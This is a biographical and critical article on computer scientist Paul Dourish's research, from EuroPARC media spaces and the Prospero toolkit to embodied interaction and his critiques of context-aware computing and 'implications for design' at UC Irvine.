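# Paul Dourish: a career in computing research, from EuroPARC and Xerox PARC to UC Irvine

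## Edinburgh, EuroPARC and the UCL doctorate, 1989–1996

Paul Dourish, born in Glasgow in 1966, is a computer scientist and a professor of informatics at the University of California, Irvine. He began by building software for people who work together, and later came to study computing with the methods of anthropology and sociology. On his home page, he describes his subject as "the contexts in which digital practices emerge and evolve".

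Dourish's early work belongs to two neighbouring fields, human-computer interaction (HCI) and computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW). HCI is the study and design of how people use computers. CSCW is the study of how people work together and of the computer systems that support this work. It dates from a workshop that Irene Greif and Paul Cashman held at MIT in 1984, and anthropologists and sociologists joined the field very early. Their contributions included ethnography, which is research by prolonged observation of, and participation in, people's everyday activity. An ethnographer of air traffic control, for example, sits in the control room for weeks and watches how the controllers handle each flight.

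Many of the sociologists also brought ethnomethodology, a school that studies the methods by which people make their actions understandable to one another. According to Dourish's *Open Implementation and Flexibility in CSCW Toolkits* (1996), Harold Garfinkel and his associates developed the approach in the 1960s against the view that people act out the rules and roles of their social group. They held that people improvise from moment to moment, and that this improvising produces the regularities sociologists find. This creates a problem for software designers. If clerks get through the day partly by departing from the office manual's rules for how a claim form moves from desk to desk, a program that enforces those rules will get in their way. Lucy Suchman's book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) applied this thinking to how people deal with machines, and Dourish later thanked her for his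 own inclination towards the social.

### Edinburgh and the Cambridge laboratory

Dourish earned his first degree, in artificial intelligence and computer science, at the University of Edinburgh in 1989. His teachers included Robin Milner, a theorist of programming languages, and Alan Bundy, who works on automated reasoning. In a notice from UC Irvine (2026), he says his time in those two subjects at Edinburgh grounded his later career. After graduating, he went to work for Xerox in Cambridge.

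Rank Xerox EuroPARC opened in Cambridge, England, in 1987. Its sister laboratory was Xerox PARC (Palo Alto Research Center), the copier company's laboratory in California, where researchers in the 1970s had built a personal computer with windows and a mouse years before such machines went on general sale. According to Mackay (1992), in *Spontaneous Interaction in Virtual Multimedia Space*, EuroPARC had about 30 research and administrative staff, including sociologists and psychologists as well as computer scientists. They worked in Ravenscroft House, which had 27 rooms on four floors, with two separate clusters of rooms on each floor. People in different clusters could go a whole day without seeing each other.

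The building was a nuisance, but it was also an inexpensive model of an organisation spread over several sites. The staff responded with RAVE (the Ravenscroft Audio Video Environment), a media space in which a permanent network of cameras, monitors and microphones linked offices and common rooms. Everyone, including the administrators, had the equipment and could move the camera, cap the lens or unplug the equipment.

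Dourish wrote Godard, the program that controlled the connections. To see whether a colleague was free, a researcher pressed an on-screen button for a "glance". Godard checked whether the colleague had given her permission, which he could do name by name, and then played the sound of an opening door in his office. She saw three seconds of one-way video, followed by the sound of a closing door, and Godard restored her monitor's previous display. Users set permissions for each service rather than for the camera, so the same colleague could accept glances from everybody but reserve the "office share", a link that two people might leave open for months, for one close collaborator.

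EuroPARC deliberately allowed one-way viewing, which was a debatable choice. At Bellcore, the research company of the American regional telephone firms, designers had ruled that anyone who looked at a colleague must be visible in return, as in ordinary life. EuroPARC's staff did not want that rule because a face appearing on the monitor calls for some response, and they valued being able to check on someone without interrupting. As safeguards, they relied on permission in advance, an audible cue and a good deal of trust.

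Mackay also records habits that nobody had designed. Most people left their monitors showing the common room, waited until about four colleagues had gathered there, and then all came up at once. A researcher who sat in view of the common room camera was inviting conversation, but an administrator in the same chair was on a break, and it was bad manners to bring her work. Both looked the same on the monitor, so viewers needed to know the laboratory's customs to interpret what they saw.

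### Portholes

Xerox PARC, some 6,000 miles away in California, also had a media space, but a full video link with EuroPARC would have cost far too much. A view of a common room does not need live video, so Dourish and Sara Bly, a researcher at PARC, were able to connect the two sites with Portholes, a system that exchanged still pictures.

Equipment at each site captured stills from cameras in offices and common areas, and a local server stored each picture with details such as the person's name and email address. When someone in Palo Alto chose to display an office in Cambridge, the Palo Alto server got the picture from the Cambridge server and kept a copy. The viewing program on the user's workstation read only from the local server, so browsing stayed quick despite the slow transatlantic link. The program showed the pictures in a grid and refreshed them every few minutes. Clicking a picture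 opened a menu for sending that person an email, and one version also let people attach short sound recordings.

Dourish and Bly reported on Portholes in 1992, after four months of regular use. It had 15 users, 8 at EuroPARC and 7 at PARC. Dourish and Bly asked them all to note their use over three days and fill in a questionnaire, and 11 replied. Ten of those used Portholes at least a few times a day. Some used it as a tool, to check whether a colleague was in before walking down the corridor, and others enjoyed the company. Staff in Cambridge noticed that one man at PARC was working late nights on his dissertation, and someone working late in California watched the sun rise over Parker's Piece, the green behind EuroPARC. Users complained that the pictures were stale or unreliable, that the grid took up space on the screen, and that not much happened.

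A small trial among colleagues can show that people will keep such a system running during ordinary work, and it reveals uses that a designer might not have guessed. It gives little evidence about effects, because the users shared research interests, most had met, and several had asked to join. Dourish and Bly said that informal messages between the sites had increased, but this was their own observation, and they declined to quantify the benefits of awareness. The trial also gave no evidence about people who dislike cameras, since every user already had one in the office.

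*NYNEX Portholes* (1997), by Lee, Girgensohn and Schlueter, describes what happened when they rebuilt Portholes for the web and offered it to people at NYNEX, the telephone company for New York and New England. Five objections kept coming up. Some people were camera-shy. Some suspected that managers would use the pictures to check whether they were working, and one person called the system "Peepholes". Others wanted an easier way to get privacy. Others disliked having the system take their picture on its own schedule, and one user quit in anger after it caught an embarrassing pose. Users also objected that the grid showed them whom they could see but not who could see them.

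Lee and colleagues tried several remedies: blurred pictures, a bar that showed movement without showing the person, a way to delete a bad picture, and a list of everyone who had looked in the previous five minutes. Most users left the blur setting alone and turned the camera off when they wanted privacy. The designers' favorite idea came from users, who proposed fixing the camera to the office door so that closing the door would also block the view. Much of this evidence is first reactions, some of them from visitors who only saw a demonstration, so it is a poor guide to how people feel after months of use. But such a system needs most of a group to join, and people decide whether to join based on their first reactions. In several of the NYNEX complaints, people were also in effect asking for the reciprocity that EuroPARC's staff had chosen to do without.

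### Awareness and the shared editor

Portholes was meant to support "awareness", a word that CSCW researchers used loosely. In *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces*, also from 1992, Dourish and his EuroPARC colleague Victoria Bellotti defined it as "an understanding of the activities of others" that gives a context for one's own activity. The CSCW conference gave the paper its award for lasting impact in 2016.

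The definition covers knowledge of both the content and the character of other people's work. Someone writing a report with colleagues needs to know what they have written (the content) and whether they are drafting, tidying up or rethinking the whole plan (the character). Without knowing the character, she cannot tell whether to correct a clumsy paragraph or leave it alone because its author is about to throw it away.

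Designers of group-writing software often supplied this knowledge by assigning roles. If the software lists a colleague as a reviewer, and reviewers can only annotate, everyone knows roughly what she will be doing. The other usual method was to have people write it down, in messages or in a log entry describing each change. Dourish and Bellotti object to roles because roles make work predictable by restricting people, and because collaborators constantly swap roles in practice. People also can't learn the content of a colleague's work from her role. With logs, the person who writes the entry does the work and the others get any benefit, which is uncertain because the writer has to guess what they will want to know and when.

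Their alternative was to provide the information through the shared document, with no extra effort from anyone. They studied this with Judy and Gary Olson, using ShrEdit, an editor in which several people could type into the same text at once and see each other's words appear. The participants were designers in groups of three who had worked together before. They sat in separate rooms with an audio link, a video link or both. After two 20-minute practice problems, each group had 90 minutes to design an unstaffed, 24-hour post office that would sell stamps and weigh parcels. Dourish and Bellotti based their account on the videotapes of four groups.

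ShrEdit imposed no procedure, and the groups organised themselves differently. One gave each designer a window in which the others agreed not to type, and added another window for all three. People moved back and forth between separate work and discussion. A designer would stop typing, watch the others' text grow, and then interrupt. One designer, who had been busy elsewhere in the document and had not been assigned to review the passage, objected to the claim that the post office would have no salaries to pay. He said it would have fewer, because something would always need fixing. The groups hardly used private windows. They complained that they could not see one another's cursors and kept having to ask where somebody was.

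The tapes are good evidence that a small group can coordinate without roles or logs, but they don't show why. The designers talked throughout, and Dourish and Bellotti say that talk dominated the sessions, so some of the credit belongs to the audio link. No comparison group worked under assigned roles. Each group had three people who knew each other and worked together for an hour and a half. A document written by fifty people over a year might well need a designated editor. Dourish and Bellotti also proposed an extension for people working at different times, in which the document would keep visible traces of past activity, much as marks in the margin show changed lines. The paper argues for this design but does not report a trial of it.

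In light of the complaints at NYNEX, the argument about effort also seems incomplete. Passive collection saves people the work of reporting on themselves, but it takes away their control over what is reported. This matters less in a shared document, where others see text the writer meant for the group, than with a camera, which also picks up things people didn't mean to share.

### The thesis and the inside of software

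ShrEdit also had a feature that bears on Dourish's next project: it locked text, so that nobody could edit a passage that someone else had selected. Programmers use locks to keep data consistent, and normally regard the choice as a technical one. But they may also limit how colleagues can talk, without noticing, because locks can stop people from highlighting a sentence to point at it during a discussion. Dourish's *Using Metalevel Techniques in a Flexible Toolkit for CSCW Applications* takes the highlighting example from a 1994 study by Saul Greenberg and David Marwood.

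Dourish addressed that problem in his doctoral thesis, which he submitted to University College London (UCL) in June 1996. He had stayed on the staff of the Cambridge laboratory while he studied. An archived project page from that laboratory, Naver Labs Europe's *Metalevel Representations in Interactive Systems*, lists two reports from 1994 in which he was already working out the main ideas. In the thesis's acknowledgements, he names EuroPARC, UCL and Xerox PARC as its three homes. He thanks Jon Crowcroft, a networking researcher at UCL, for "guidance, advice, criticism and beer", but does not call him or anyone else his supervisor.

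A toolkit is a collection of ready-made parts from which programmers assemble applications. Each part is an abstraction. A programmer who uses a "shared document" gets commands for opening and editing it, but does not see how the toolkit copies the text between machines or resolves conflicting edits. Hiding these details is normally good practice, because it lets programmers build large systems out of parts they do not have to understand. Dourish argues that it fails when the hidden choices affect what people can do. He borrows an example from Gregor Kiczales, a computer scientist at PARC. A spreadsheet cell, like a window, is a rectangle on the screen that displays text and responds to the mouse, so a programmer might try to build a spreadsheet of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns out of a million windows. On an ordinary system the program would run very slowly or crash, because the window software's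 developers assumed that people would open a few windows at a time. Programmers cannot learn of that assumption from the list of commands.

This problem is worse in a toolkit for group work. Any one way of handling clashes suits some groups and hampers others, and the same group may need different ways at different times. The toolkit's developer has to choose one long before any of these groups exists. Adding options helps only the groups whose needs the developer foresaw.

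Open implementation, an approach that Kiczales and others were developing at PARC, lets programmers inspect and adjust, in a controlled way, how a software component works inside. The component has one set of commands for ordinary use and a second that gives access to a simplified model of its workings. Changing the model changes how the component behaves. Programmers who are happy with the defaults can ignore the second set.

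Programmers hide the inside of a component partly so that its author can rewrite it later without breaking other people's software, and an open component seems to give up that freedom. Dourish replies that the second set of commands exposes a designed model, not the raw code, so an author can replace the code and keep the model. The reply is sound, but it depends heavily on choosing the right things to expose. His own toolkit, Prospero, opened up the distribution of data and the handling of consistency, but left other areas, such as how people join and leave a session, for later work.

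In Prospero, named after the magician in *The Tempest*, Dourish treated each person's actions on shared data as a separate stream, whereas most systems try to prevent inconsistency by letting one person act at a time. While two people work apart, their versions of the data drift apart, which he called divergence, and the system synchronises them from time to time. The gap between synchronisations might be milliseconds for people typing together, or days for someone travelling with a laptop. Longer gaps make the versions harder to reconcile, so Prospero needed a way to limit divergence.

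The thesis illustrates the method with a bibliography that several researchers share. Say that Ann and Ben each take a copy away for the week. With ordinary locks, Ann's copy would shut Ben out until she returned it. But people mostly add references to a bibliography and seldom alter old ones, and two additions rarely clash. The programmer who builds the application knows this and can tell Prospero, by defining "safe writes", which only add entries, as a separate kind of action. The week then goes as follows:

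1. Before leaving, Ann's program sends a promise, a description of what she intends to do: read entries and make safe writes.
2. The program holding the main copy answers with a consistency guarantee, which is an undertaking that it will be able to merge her work afterwards. Ben makes the same promise and gets a guarantee too, because any number of people may hold this kind at once.
3. Ann adds three references and Ben adds two. Their copies have diverged.
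4. When they reconnect, Prospero synchronises the streams, and both end up with all five.

A third colleague, Cara, wants to revise existing entries, so she has to ask for a general write. The system refuses it while anyone else holds a guarantee to write. A traditional lock is therefore one extreme case of the scheme, in which an absolute promise is exchanged for an absolute guarantee.

Prospero also allows for the improvised work that the ethnomethodologists described. If Ann notices a wrong date in an old entry and corrects it, she breaks her promise. Prospero lets her, but its guarantee no longer holds, and the application's programmer decides what happens next. The system might accept the correction if it conflicts with nothing. If Cara has meanwhile changed the same date, it might keep both versions and mark the conflict for the two of them to resolve. Dourish called this last outcome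 syntactic consistency, meaning that the database works and everyone sees the same data, but people still have to decide what it should contain.

For each of these categories, such as "safe write", Prospero applies only the rules that the programmer has attached to the label. If Ann and Ben both add the same book, their two safe writes will produce a duplicate unless the programmer has anticipated the problem. Dourish saw an advantage in giving programmers this responsibility, since the person building a bibliography knows more about bibliographies than a toolkit's developer does.

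He offered two applications as evidence. Eureka was a drawing program in which several people worked on one picture at once, each machine holding a full copy. Bugspray was a database of software faults with a central copy, which users updated when they chose to. He argued that none of six existing toolkits could support both without the programmer rebuilding much of the machinery, whereas in Prospero the difference between the two styles of synchronisation was three lines of code. This is fair evidence of Prospero's range, but it doesn't show whether other programmers would find the toolkit manageable or whether groups would work any better with the results. Dourish calls Prospero a "proof-of-concept" in the later journal article.

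In the final chapter of the thesis, Dourish points to work he had already begun with Graham Button, a sociologist at EuroPARC. Ethnomethodologists use the word "account" for the way people's conduct shows others what they are doing. Dourish and Button proposed that software could give users accounts of its own operation, built on the same kind of internal model that Prospero gave programmers.

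## Apple, Xerox PARC and the book on embodied interaction, 1996–2001

Two months after submitting his thesis, Dourish joined Apple Research Laboratories in Cupertino, California. His entry on *The Apple HI Alumni (AHA) Page*, a directory of people who had worked on Apple's human interfaces, lists him in the Discourse Architecture Laboratory from August 1996 until May 1997. As a senior research scientist, he studied how to structure software to support improvised work, much as he had in his thesis.

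Dourish joined Apple at a bad time. In March 1997 the company announced that it would stop investing in technology projects unrelated to its core business (MacTech, *Apple Computer Details Restructuring Plans*, 1997). One of his colleagues in the laboratory lost his job that month. Dourish went to Xerox PARC, where he was a Senior Member of Research Staff in the Computer Science Laboratory until he left for Irvine in 2000. Apple's research division lasted a few months after he left Apple. Miller (1998), one of its former program managers, dates its end to late 1997 in *The Apple Advanced Technology Group*.

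### Space and place

Dourish's best-known paper of these years is *Re-Place-ing Space* (1996), which he wrote with Steve Harrison, a PARC researcher with a background in architecture. It distinguishes space, the physical or simulated layout of a setting, from place, the shared understanding of how to behave there. Its ideas came from the media spaces at PARC and EuroPARC. The published paper gives Dourish's address as Apple, but a draft from March 1996 still lists him at EuroPARC.

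At the time, many programs for groups imitated buildings. In a MUD, a text-based online world that many people used at once, a user typed her way from one "room" to the next and saw mainly what happened in the room she was in. Some virtual reality systems worked out who could notice whom partly from how far apart their figures stood. Harrison and Dourish objected to the reasoning behind such designs. Their argument runs as follows:

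1. Designers copy the layout of the physical world because they want people online to behave as appropriately as they do in person, for example by seeing when to join a conversation and when to leave it alone.
2. In person, people know how to behave because they share an understanding of what a setting is for.
3. The layout does not supply that understanding.
4. So designers who copy the layout cannot count on getting the behaviour. They should give people the means to develop the understanding for themselves.

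Most of the paper's examples concern the claim about layout. A conference hall and a theatre have similar lighting and seating, yet conference speakers rarely sing. A community hall might hold a rock concert, a sports match and a religious service in the same week, and people behave differently at each although the building stays the same. Harrison and Dourish also found places with no layout at all, such as the discussion groups on Usenet, an early internet message system. The groups all ran on the same technology, but complaints about spelling were welcome in alt.peeves and out of order in a group about network protocols.

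These examples show that a layout is not enough to produce appropriate behaviour and that people can sometimes manage without one. Harrison and Dourish still accept that layout creates opportunities and constraints. They summarise the relationship as "Space is the opportunity; place is the understood reality."

Harrison and Dourish also compared two experiments that linked public office areas by video. Bellcore's link used an elaborate camera array and projected life-size images, but its designers reported that it lacked something they could not identify. Xerox's link between Palo Alto and Portland used fairly cheap cameras on wheeled tripods, which anyone could push around, and its users remembered it as wonderful. Harrison and Dourish think one critical difference was that the Xerox staff could make the equipment their own. This is plausible, but two cases are too few to confirm it. The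 Xerox link also joined the halves of a single research group, whose members would have had plenty to talk about over any equipment.

The long-running "office shares" between pairs of colleagues are better evidence, because people's habits changed while the technology stayed the same. Visitors to one of the pair began to greet the other over the link too. In one office the camera showed the occupant but not the doorway, so his distant colleague could not see who had come in. After a few months the occupant turned the whole office around to bring the door and the corridor into view.

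An ordinary online meeting supports much of the argument. The same grid of faces serves for a job interview and a leaving party, and people judge how to behave from the invitation and from who else is there. But the layout matters too. At a party in a room, twenty guests split into small groups because voices carry only a short way. In a video meeting everyone hears everyone, so only one person can usefully talk at a time, however well they all understand how parties work. The usual remedy is to divide the meeting into separate spaces, called breakout rooms.

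Harrison and Dourish saw a danger in copying such devices too literally. Some of their colleagues closed their office doors and hung up signs explaining that the doors were shut to keep out noise, not visitors. A "virtual door" that blocks every call when it is shut doesn't allow this kind of exception, because the meaning of a closed door is fixed in the software and colleagues can no longer work it out among themselves.

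Some readers disliked the terms "space" and "place". In a 2004 post, *Space and Place criticism*, the technology researcher Nicolas Nova quotes one objection, that both words are strictly geographical and that "place" refers to the fact that people never leave the physical world they walk around in. On this view, a Usenet group is a community with customs, and calling it a place adds only a metaphor. The objection has some force against the Usenet example, but it doesn't apply to the community hall, which is a physical place.

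Dourish went further in revising his own view in *Re-Space-ing Place* (2006). He described a common reading of the earlier work, in which space is a natural fact and people add place to it afterwards. He now argued that "place comes first", in a passage that Nova (2006) quotes in *Space and Place 10 years after*. On this account, people live among particular places that differ in extent and meaning. Only by later measuring and drawing maps do they arrive at space, the uniform expanse in which every point has coordinates. The common reading was fair, since the 1996 paper describes a place as generally "a space with something added".

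In *Storied spaces*, Brewer and Dourish (2008) restate the revised view and explain what it means for mobile technology. They accept that hills and walls are real, but argue that the older view confuses the world with the concepts people invented to describe it, such as infinite planes and dimensionless points. A Mercator map, for instance, is good for navigation but misrepresents the relative sizes of countries. Wireless networks likewise give a city a new structure. Someone who needs to send a file sees zones with and without a usable signal, and plans a route accordingly. A designer who thinks of a phone as operating within a fixed space will miss how it changes the way people divide up the city. The CSCW conference gave the 1996 paper its lasting impact award in 2021.

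### Placeless Documents

At PARC, Dourish worked on a different kind of spatial metaphor, the folder. He was part of the Placeless Documents project, which aimed to build a document system in which files did not need a particular location. One of his main collaborators was Keith Edwards, who had also built a toolkit for group work.

In a hierarchy of folders, each file sits in one place, so whoever files it has to decide which feature matters most. A budget for a joint project could go under budgets, under the project or under the partner's name. Presto, the research project's prototype, let people attach properties to a document and find it through any of them. A property might be a plain label, such as "budget", or a label with a value, such as a deadline.

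Suppose Maya is writing a grant application with her colleague Tom. She labels it "grant application" and "with Tom", and gives it a deadline of 1 March. It then appears when she searches for everything due this month or everything she is doing with Tom. She can save either search as a collection, which works like a folder that fills automatically. She can also add a stray spreadsheet to the collection by hand, or remove a document that matches the search but does not belong there. Tom has his own set of properties for the same application, so when he labels it "to review", his label does not clutter Maya's view.

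The full Placeless system added active properties, which carry a label and program code that runs when somebody uses the document. Maya could attach one that stores a backup every time anyone saves the application. Tom, who reads English slowly, could attach one that translates the text whenever he opens it. The translator sits between the stored file and Tom's word processor, so the word processor needs no changes and Maya still sees her original. Active properties gave document users some of the power that open implementation gave programmers.

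The flexibility caused both technical and social problems. Computers save time by keeping copies of recently opened files, but Maya's copy of the application is no use to Tom if he sees a translation, and an active property may change its output from one day to the next. The project's researchers wrote a paper on that problem in 1999. When everyone organises documents to suit themselves, it is also hard to find anything in a colleague's system. Dourish, John Lamping and Tom Rodden looked for ways to let people customise a shared set of categories and still understand one another's versions.

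In a 2003 paper on the project, Dourish asked what makes a technology easy to appropriate, meaning to adopt and adapt to one's own working practices. Most researchers had treated this as a question about organisations and their cultures, but Dourish looked for the technical features that help, using applications built on Placeless Documents. One lesson was that people should be able to hold different views of the same information, as Maya and Tom do, without first agreeing on a scheme. Another was that functions should not be confined to single applications. If backup or translation belongs to the document, people can combine it with other services as they need. These principles are sensible, but they come from a research prototype and its applications, which offer much less evidence of how often people in an ordinary office would adapt a system than of what makes adaptation possible.

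Xerox also sought patents on the work. The *Publications* page on Dourish's website lists 19 US patents, issued between 2001 and 2006, after he had left the company. On 13 of them, all his co-inventors also wrote papers with him on Placeless Documents. These include methods for attaching services to a document through its properties, assembling a "virtual document" from parts of several others, and tagging related files. Most of the rest also concern documents or the office procedures that documents pass through. The patents are not evidence that anyone outside the laboratory used the system.

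### Technomethodology

While building these systems, Dourish was also trying to work out what sociology could offer the people who build them. In 1996 he and Graham Button, a sociologist at EuroPARC, published a conference paper on "technomethodology", their proposal that ethnomethodology should inform the foundations of system design. They published a longer journal article on it in 1998.

By then sociologists commonly observed workplaces and passed their findings to design teams. Button and Dourish saw a problem with this. Ethnomethodologists describe in detail how people get a job done with the tools they have, but a new system changes the tools, and with them the practices that the study described. For example, clerks might keep track of urgent claims by leaving the paper forms at an angle in the tray. A designer can hardly put that angle into a database, and once the paper is gone the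 observation no longer applies.

Button and Dourish suggested that designers should learn from ethnomethodology's basic concepts as well as from its reports. The concept they developed furthest was accountability, which lies behind the "accounts" in Dourish's thesis. A driver gives such an account when she slows down well before a crossing, showing the pedestrian that she is stopping. Ordinary software is poor at giving accounts. If the progress bar sticks at 40 per cent while someone is copying a large file to another machine, the user cannot tell whether the fault lies with the disk, the network or the other machine, and so doesn't know whether to wait or start again. A program that gave an account of the copying might show the data leaving the disk and crossing the network.

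In a position paper for a March 1997 workshop, Dourish distinguishes these accounts from help messages and other commentary added from outside. He says the accounts should arise from the system's own activity, as slowing down is part of driving. He also links them to his earlier work on awareness. An accountable program would let a writer see what the computer is doing, much as a shared editor lets her see what her colleagues are doing.

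The analogy is limited because a driver can notice that the pedestrian has not seen her and flash her lights, whereas the file copier shows every user the same picture and cannot detect whether they have understood it. In ethnomethodology, accountability covers this mutual adjustment as well as the display. The concept therefore gives designers a good reason to reveal more of what a program is doing, but the sociologists' findings about people do not automatically apply to programs. The position paper proposes a direction for research and reports no trial with users.

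### *Where the Action Is*

Technomethodology applied one school of sociology to one part of design. Dourish then looked for the ideas underlying that sociology. He drafted part of the argument in an unpublished 1999 paper, *Embodied Interaction*, and MIT Press published the book, *Where the Action Is: The Foundations of Embodied Interaction*, in 2001.

The book brings together two largely separate lines of research. The first, tangible computing, aimed to let people work with computers by handling physical objects. In a well-known design by Durrell Bishop, an answering machine releases a marble for each message, and the owner plays the message by putting its marble in a hollow on the machine. This work was close to ubiquitous computing, a research programme begun at PARC to spread computing through everyday objects and settings. Dourish, Edwards and other PARC colleagues had tried something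 similar when they reprogrammed a talking toy dinosaur as a computer interface. The second line was social computing, by which Dourish meant the use of sociology in design, as in his own work on awareness and place.

Dourish treats tangible and social computing as one subject because both rely on skills that people already have from living in the world. Anyone can pick up a marble that represents a phone message and hand it to the person the message is for, and anyone who has shared an office knows how to tell whether a colleague is busy. In both cases, people learn what things mean by using them among other people, without first building a theory of the system. A household might come to treat a marble left beside someone's plate as a reminder to call back. That reminder depends on both a movable object and a custom the family shares, which shows why the two kinds of computing belong together.

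Dourish drew the theory behind this from phenomenology, a philosophical tradition founded by Edmund Husserl that starts from experience as people live it. He took from Martin Heidegger the difference between using a tool and looking at it. Someone working with a mouse normally attends to the document on the screen and acts through the mouse without noticing it, but she notices the mouse when it reaches the edge of the desk and she has to move it back. Maurice Merleau-Ponty supplied an account of the body's part in perception. Alfred Schutz had argued that people, who cannot have one another's experiences, come to share an understanding of the world through their everyday dealings. Garfinkel had drawn on Schutz when he developed ethnomethodology, the sociology that Dourish already used.

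Embodied interaction is the resulting account of computer use, in which meaning arises from acting in a physical and social world. It does not require a special device, and two people typing into a shared document are engaged in it just as much as someone moving marbles. The term therefore describes a way of looking at computer use, and is not enough by itself to distinguish good products from bad ones.

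The book's advice to designers follows from the claim that users create the meaning of a system as they use it. The designers of a shared calendar, for example, meant an entry to record an appointment, but office workers also enter fictitious meetings to keep an afternoon free for writing, and their colleagues learn to recognise these and leave them alone. Requiring every entry to have a confirmed second participant would make the records more accurate but destroy the custom. Dourish would have the designer leave such uses open and make people's actions visible enough for conventions to form. He also wants users to control how closely they are tied to a tool, so that they can work through it at one moment and stop to inspect or rearrange it at the next. These principles help designers think about a design, but a team with two workable prototypes would still need to try both.

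A more serious weakness is that the book's philosophical chapters describe a generic person. Phenomenologists describe what it is like to use a hammer or walk through a room, usually as if the experience were much the same for everyone. But a touch screen that feels like an extension of the hand to one person may be a constant obstacle to someone with a tremor, and some people may avoid a street after dark that others cross without thinking. The workplace studies in the book help somewhat, because they show that different occupations develop different customs, but the book has far less on how age, disability, gender or culture affects what people can do and where they can go.

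Dourish's later work partly answers this objection. Brewer and Dourish take examples from anthropology in which movement depends on who is moving. Some Aboriginal Australians make long detours around sites closed to people of their gender or line of descent, so two people standing at the same spot may face different landscapes. In 2013 Dourish returned to the book in an epilogue for a journal of human-computer interaction. He acknowledged in its title that the book had been partly wrong about where the action was, calling it *Where the Action Was, Wasn't, Should Have Been, and Might Yet Be*.

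## UC Irvine, informatics and the work with Genevieve Bell, from 2000

Dourish left Xerox PARC for the University of California, Irvine, in 2000. He later told UC Irvine that its computing school was "the obvious place" when he decided to return to academia, because its HCI research had always had a distinctive character. The campus also made it easy to work with people in the arts, humanities and social sciences.

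The biographical note in Dourish's *Seeking a Foundation for Context-Aware Computing* (2001) lists him as an assistant professor, usually the first rank in an American academic career. Dourish calls himself one of the founding faculty of the Department of Informatics. His papers list his address as the Department of Information and Computer Science in 2001 and the Department of Informatics in 2006, so the university probably created the department between those dates.

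Informatics at Irvine covers both building information systems and studying what happens when people use them. One of Dourish's early projects there, with the software engineer David Redmiles, combined the two. Engineers can prove that an encryption method is sound, but someone on a café's network wants to know whether the connection is secure enough for what she is about to do. The project looked for ways to show people the changing state of their system's security so that they could judge for themselves.

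Dourish also had courtesy (secondary) appointments at Irvine in Computer Science and Anthropology. By 2012 he was co-directing the Intel Science and Technology Center for Social Computing, which Intel funded. The center was based at Irvine and had partners at Cornell, Georgia Tech, Indiana University and New York University.

### Two views of context

Because people carry phones and other mobile devices from place to place, many researchers in the early 2000s wanted these devices to adjust to their surroundings, which they called context-aware computing. Many hoped it would also answer Lucy Suchman's complaint that software ignores the circumstances in which people act. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004), Dourish argued that it could not, because the engineers and the sociologists meant different things by "context".

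The engineers usually used "context" to mean data such as location, time and the identity of people nearby. A 1994 definition also included the social situation, such as whether the user was with a manager or a co-worker. Dourish found four assumptions behind these definitions and proposed an alternative to each. He called the engineers' view representational and his own interactional.

| | Representational view | Interactional view |
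|---|---|---|
| What context is | Information that a system can record | A relation: something is or is not relevant to a particular activity |
| What it includes | Designers can list the relevant features in advance | The relevant features change as the activity proceeds |
| How stable it is | The same features matter every time the activity takes place | Features matter on a particular occasion, to the people involved |
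| How it relates to activity | Activity happens inside a context that is separate from it | People produce the context through the activity |

A programmer might want a phone to silence itself whenever its owner, Nadia, is in a meeting. Under the representational view, the programmer can have the phone check her calendar, her location and the number of voices in the room. Kirsh (2001), in *The Context of Work*, includes attending a meeting among the elements from which a system might infer context, though he adds that context also includes people's mental states and social relations. These checks will work well for Nadia's budget meeting, which is in the conference room every Monday at ten.

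On Tuesday two colleagues stop at Nadia's office to chat about the weekend. One suggests that, since they are all there, they settle the travel budget. They are now in a meeting, but the calendar is still empty and the phone still detects three voices in the same office, so its data doesn't reflect the change. Then the travel agent rings. On Monday Nadia wanted every call silenced, but only the agent can tell them the prices, so the features that mattered on Monday are not the ones that matter now. The programmer could add a rule about callers, but next week the exception might be a sick child or a late train, and nobody can list every exception in advance.

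The assumption that context is separate from activity also fails. When Nadia turns her phone face down, she shows her colleagues that they have her attention, which helps turn the chat into a meeting. The phone is part of the situation it is meant to detect. Dourish makes the same point with the example of two people discussing a book. Their location is background until one of them says it is too public and suggests moving, which makes it the subject of the conversation.

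The interactional view explains Tuesday better, but it gives the programmer little help with Monday. Nadia may well prefer a phone that is usually right to one she has to silence herself. If the phone learned from her corrections, it could work without a fixed list of features, though it would not understand meetings as she does. Dourish's argument therefore refutes the claim that sensors can capture context, but not the more modest claim that sensor data is useful evidence about it.

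Dourish advised designers to let people see and adjust what a system is doing, an idea he had been developing since his thesis. A phone might show that it is silent because its owner's calendar lists a meeting, and let the owner overrule it with one touch. Another of his examples was software in which colleagues arrange documents on the screen like cards on a table. The program recognises the piles and columns they make, so they can work out their categories as they go. He did not offer step-by-step guidelines because he thought researchers understood the technology too poorly, and his main aim was to correct the concept.

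### "Implications for Design" and its critics

Designers had taken up the sociologists' observations about context without the theory behind them. Dourish thought they were treating ethnography in the same way. At CHI, the main HCI conference, papers reporting fieldwork normally ended with a section headed "Implications for Design", and reviewers tended to mark down papers that lacked one. Dourish (2006) argued in *Implications for Design* that this section was a poor measure of an ethnography's value.

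His main reason was that the list of recommendations leaves out the analysis. An ethnographer explains how people in a workplace make sense of what they do, rather than just collecting facts for designers, and her own position affects what she can learn. For example, a nurse may describe a ward's record system differently to a visiting manager than to a trainee. A reader who looks only at the five suggested features on the last page will miss the explanation, which could have been useful for many other systems.

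Dourish's example was a study of the internet in Trinidad by Daniel Miller and Don Slater. Many Trinidadians had emigrated, and the internet helped families keep up the contact that was central to their idea of being "Trini". The study's value lay in challenging the common belief that going online means entering a virtual world apart from everyday life, rather than in recommending features for Trinidadian users. Designers anywhere could learn from that.

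He also objected to the division of labour that the closing section implied, which put ethnographers in the service of designers. Computer scientists themselves resent that position when other scientists treat them as hired programmers. The division also treated users as recipients of a finished product, although they go on adapting technology long after its designers have left. Dourish thought the gap between a design and its use, which some researchers wanted to close, was "where all the interesting stuff happens". He also borrowed a harsher comparison from Suchman, who had likened the reports that design teams wanted about users to those that colonial administrators once wanted from anthropologists about the people they governed.

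Dourish accepted that recommendations can be useful, and praised the work of Lancaster ethnographers with designers on air traffic control. A year later, Dourish (2007) restated his claim more narrowly, arguing that a marked section of implications is not the best test of a paper's quality. The convention continued despite his criticism, and on the blog inkdroid (2017), a researcher who had struggled to find concrete implications for design in his own study was grateful to a colleague for pointing him to Dourish's later writing on the subject.

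The narrow claim is convincing, but if reviewers stop asking for recommendations, they need another way to judge whether an explanation is useful. Dourish said that ethnography should provide models and ways of thinking, but he did not explain how to judge them.

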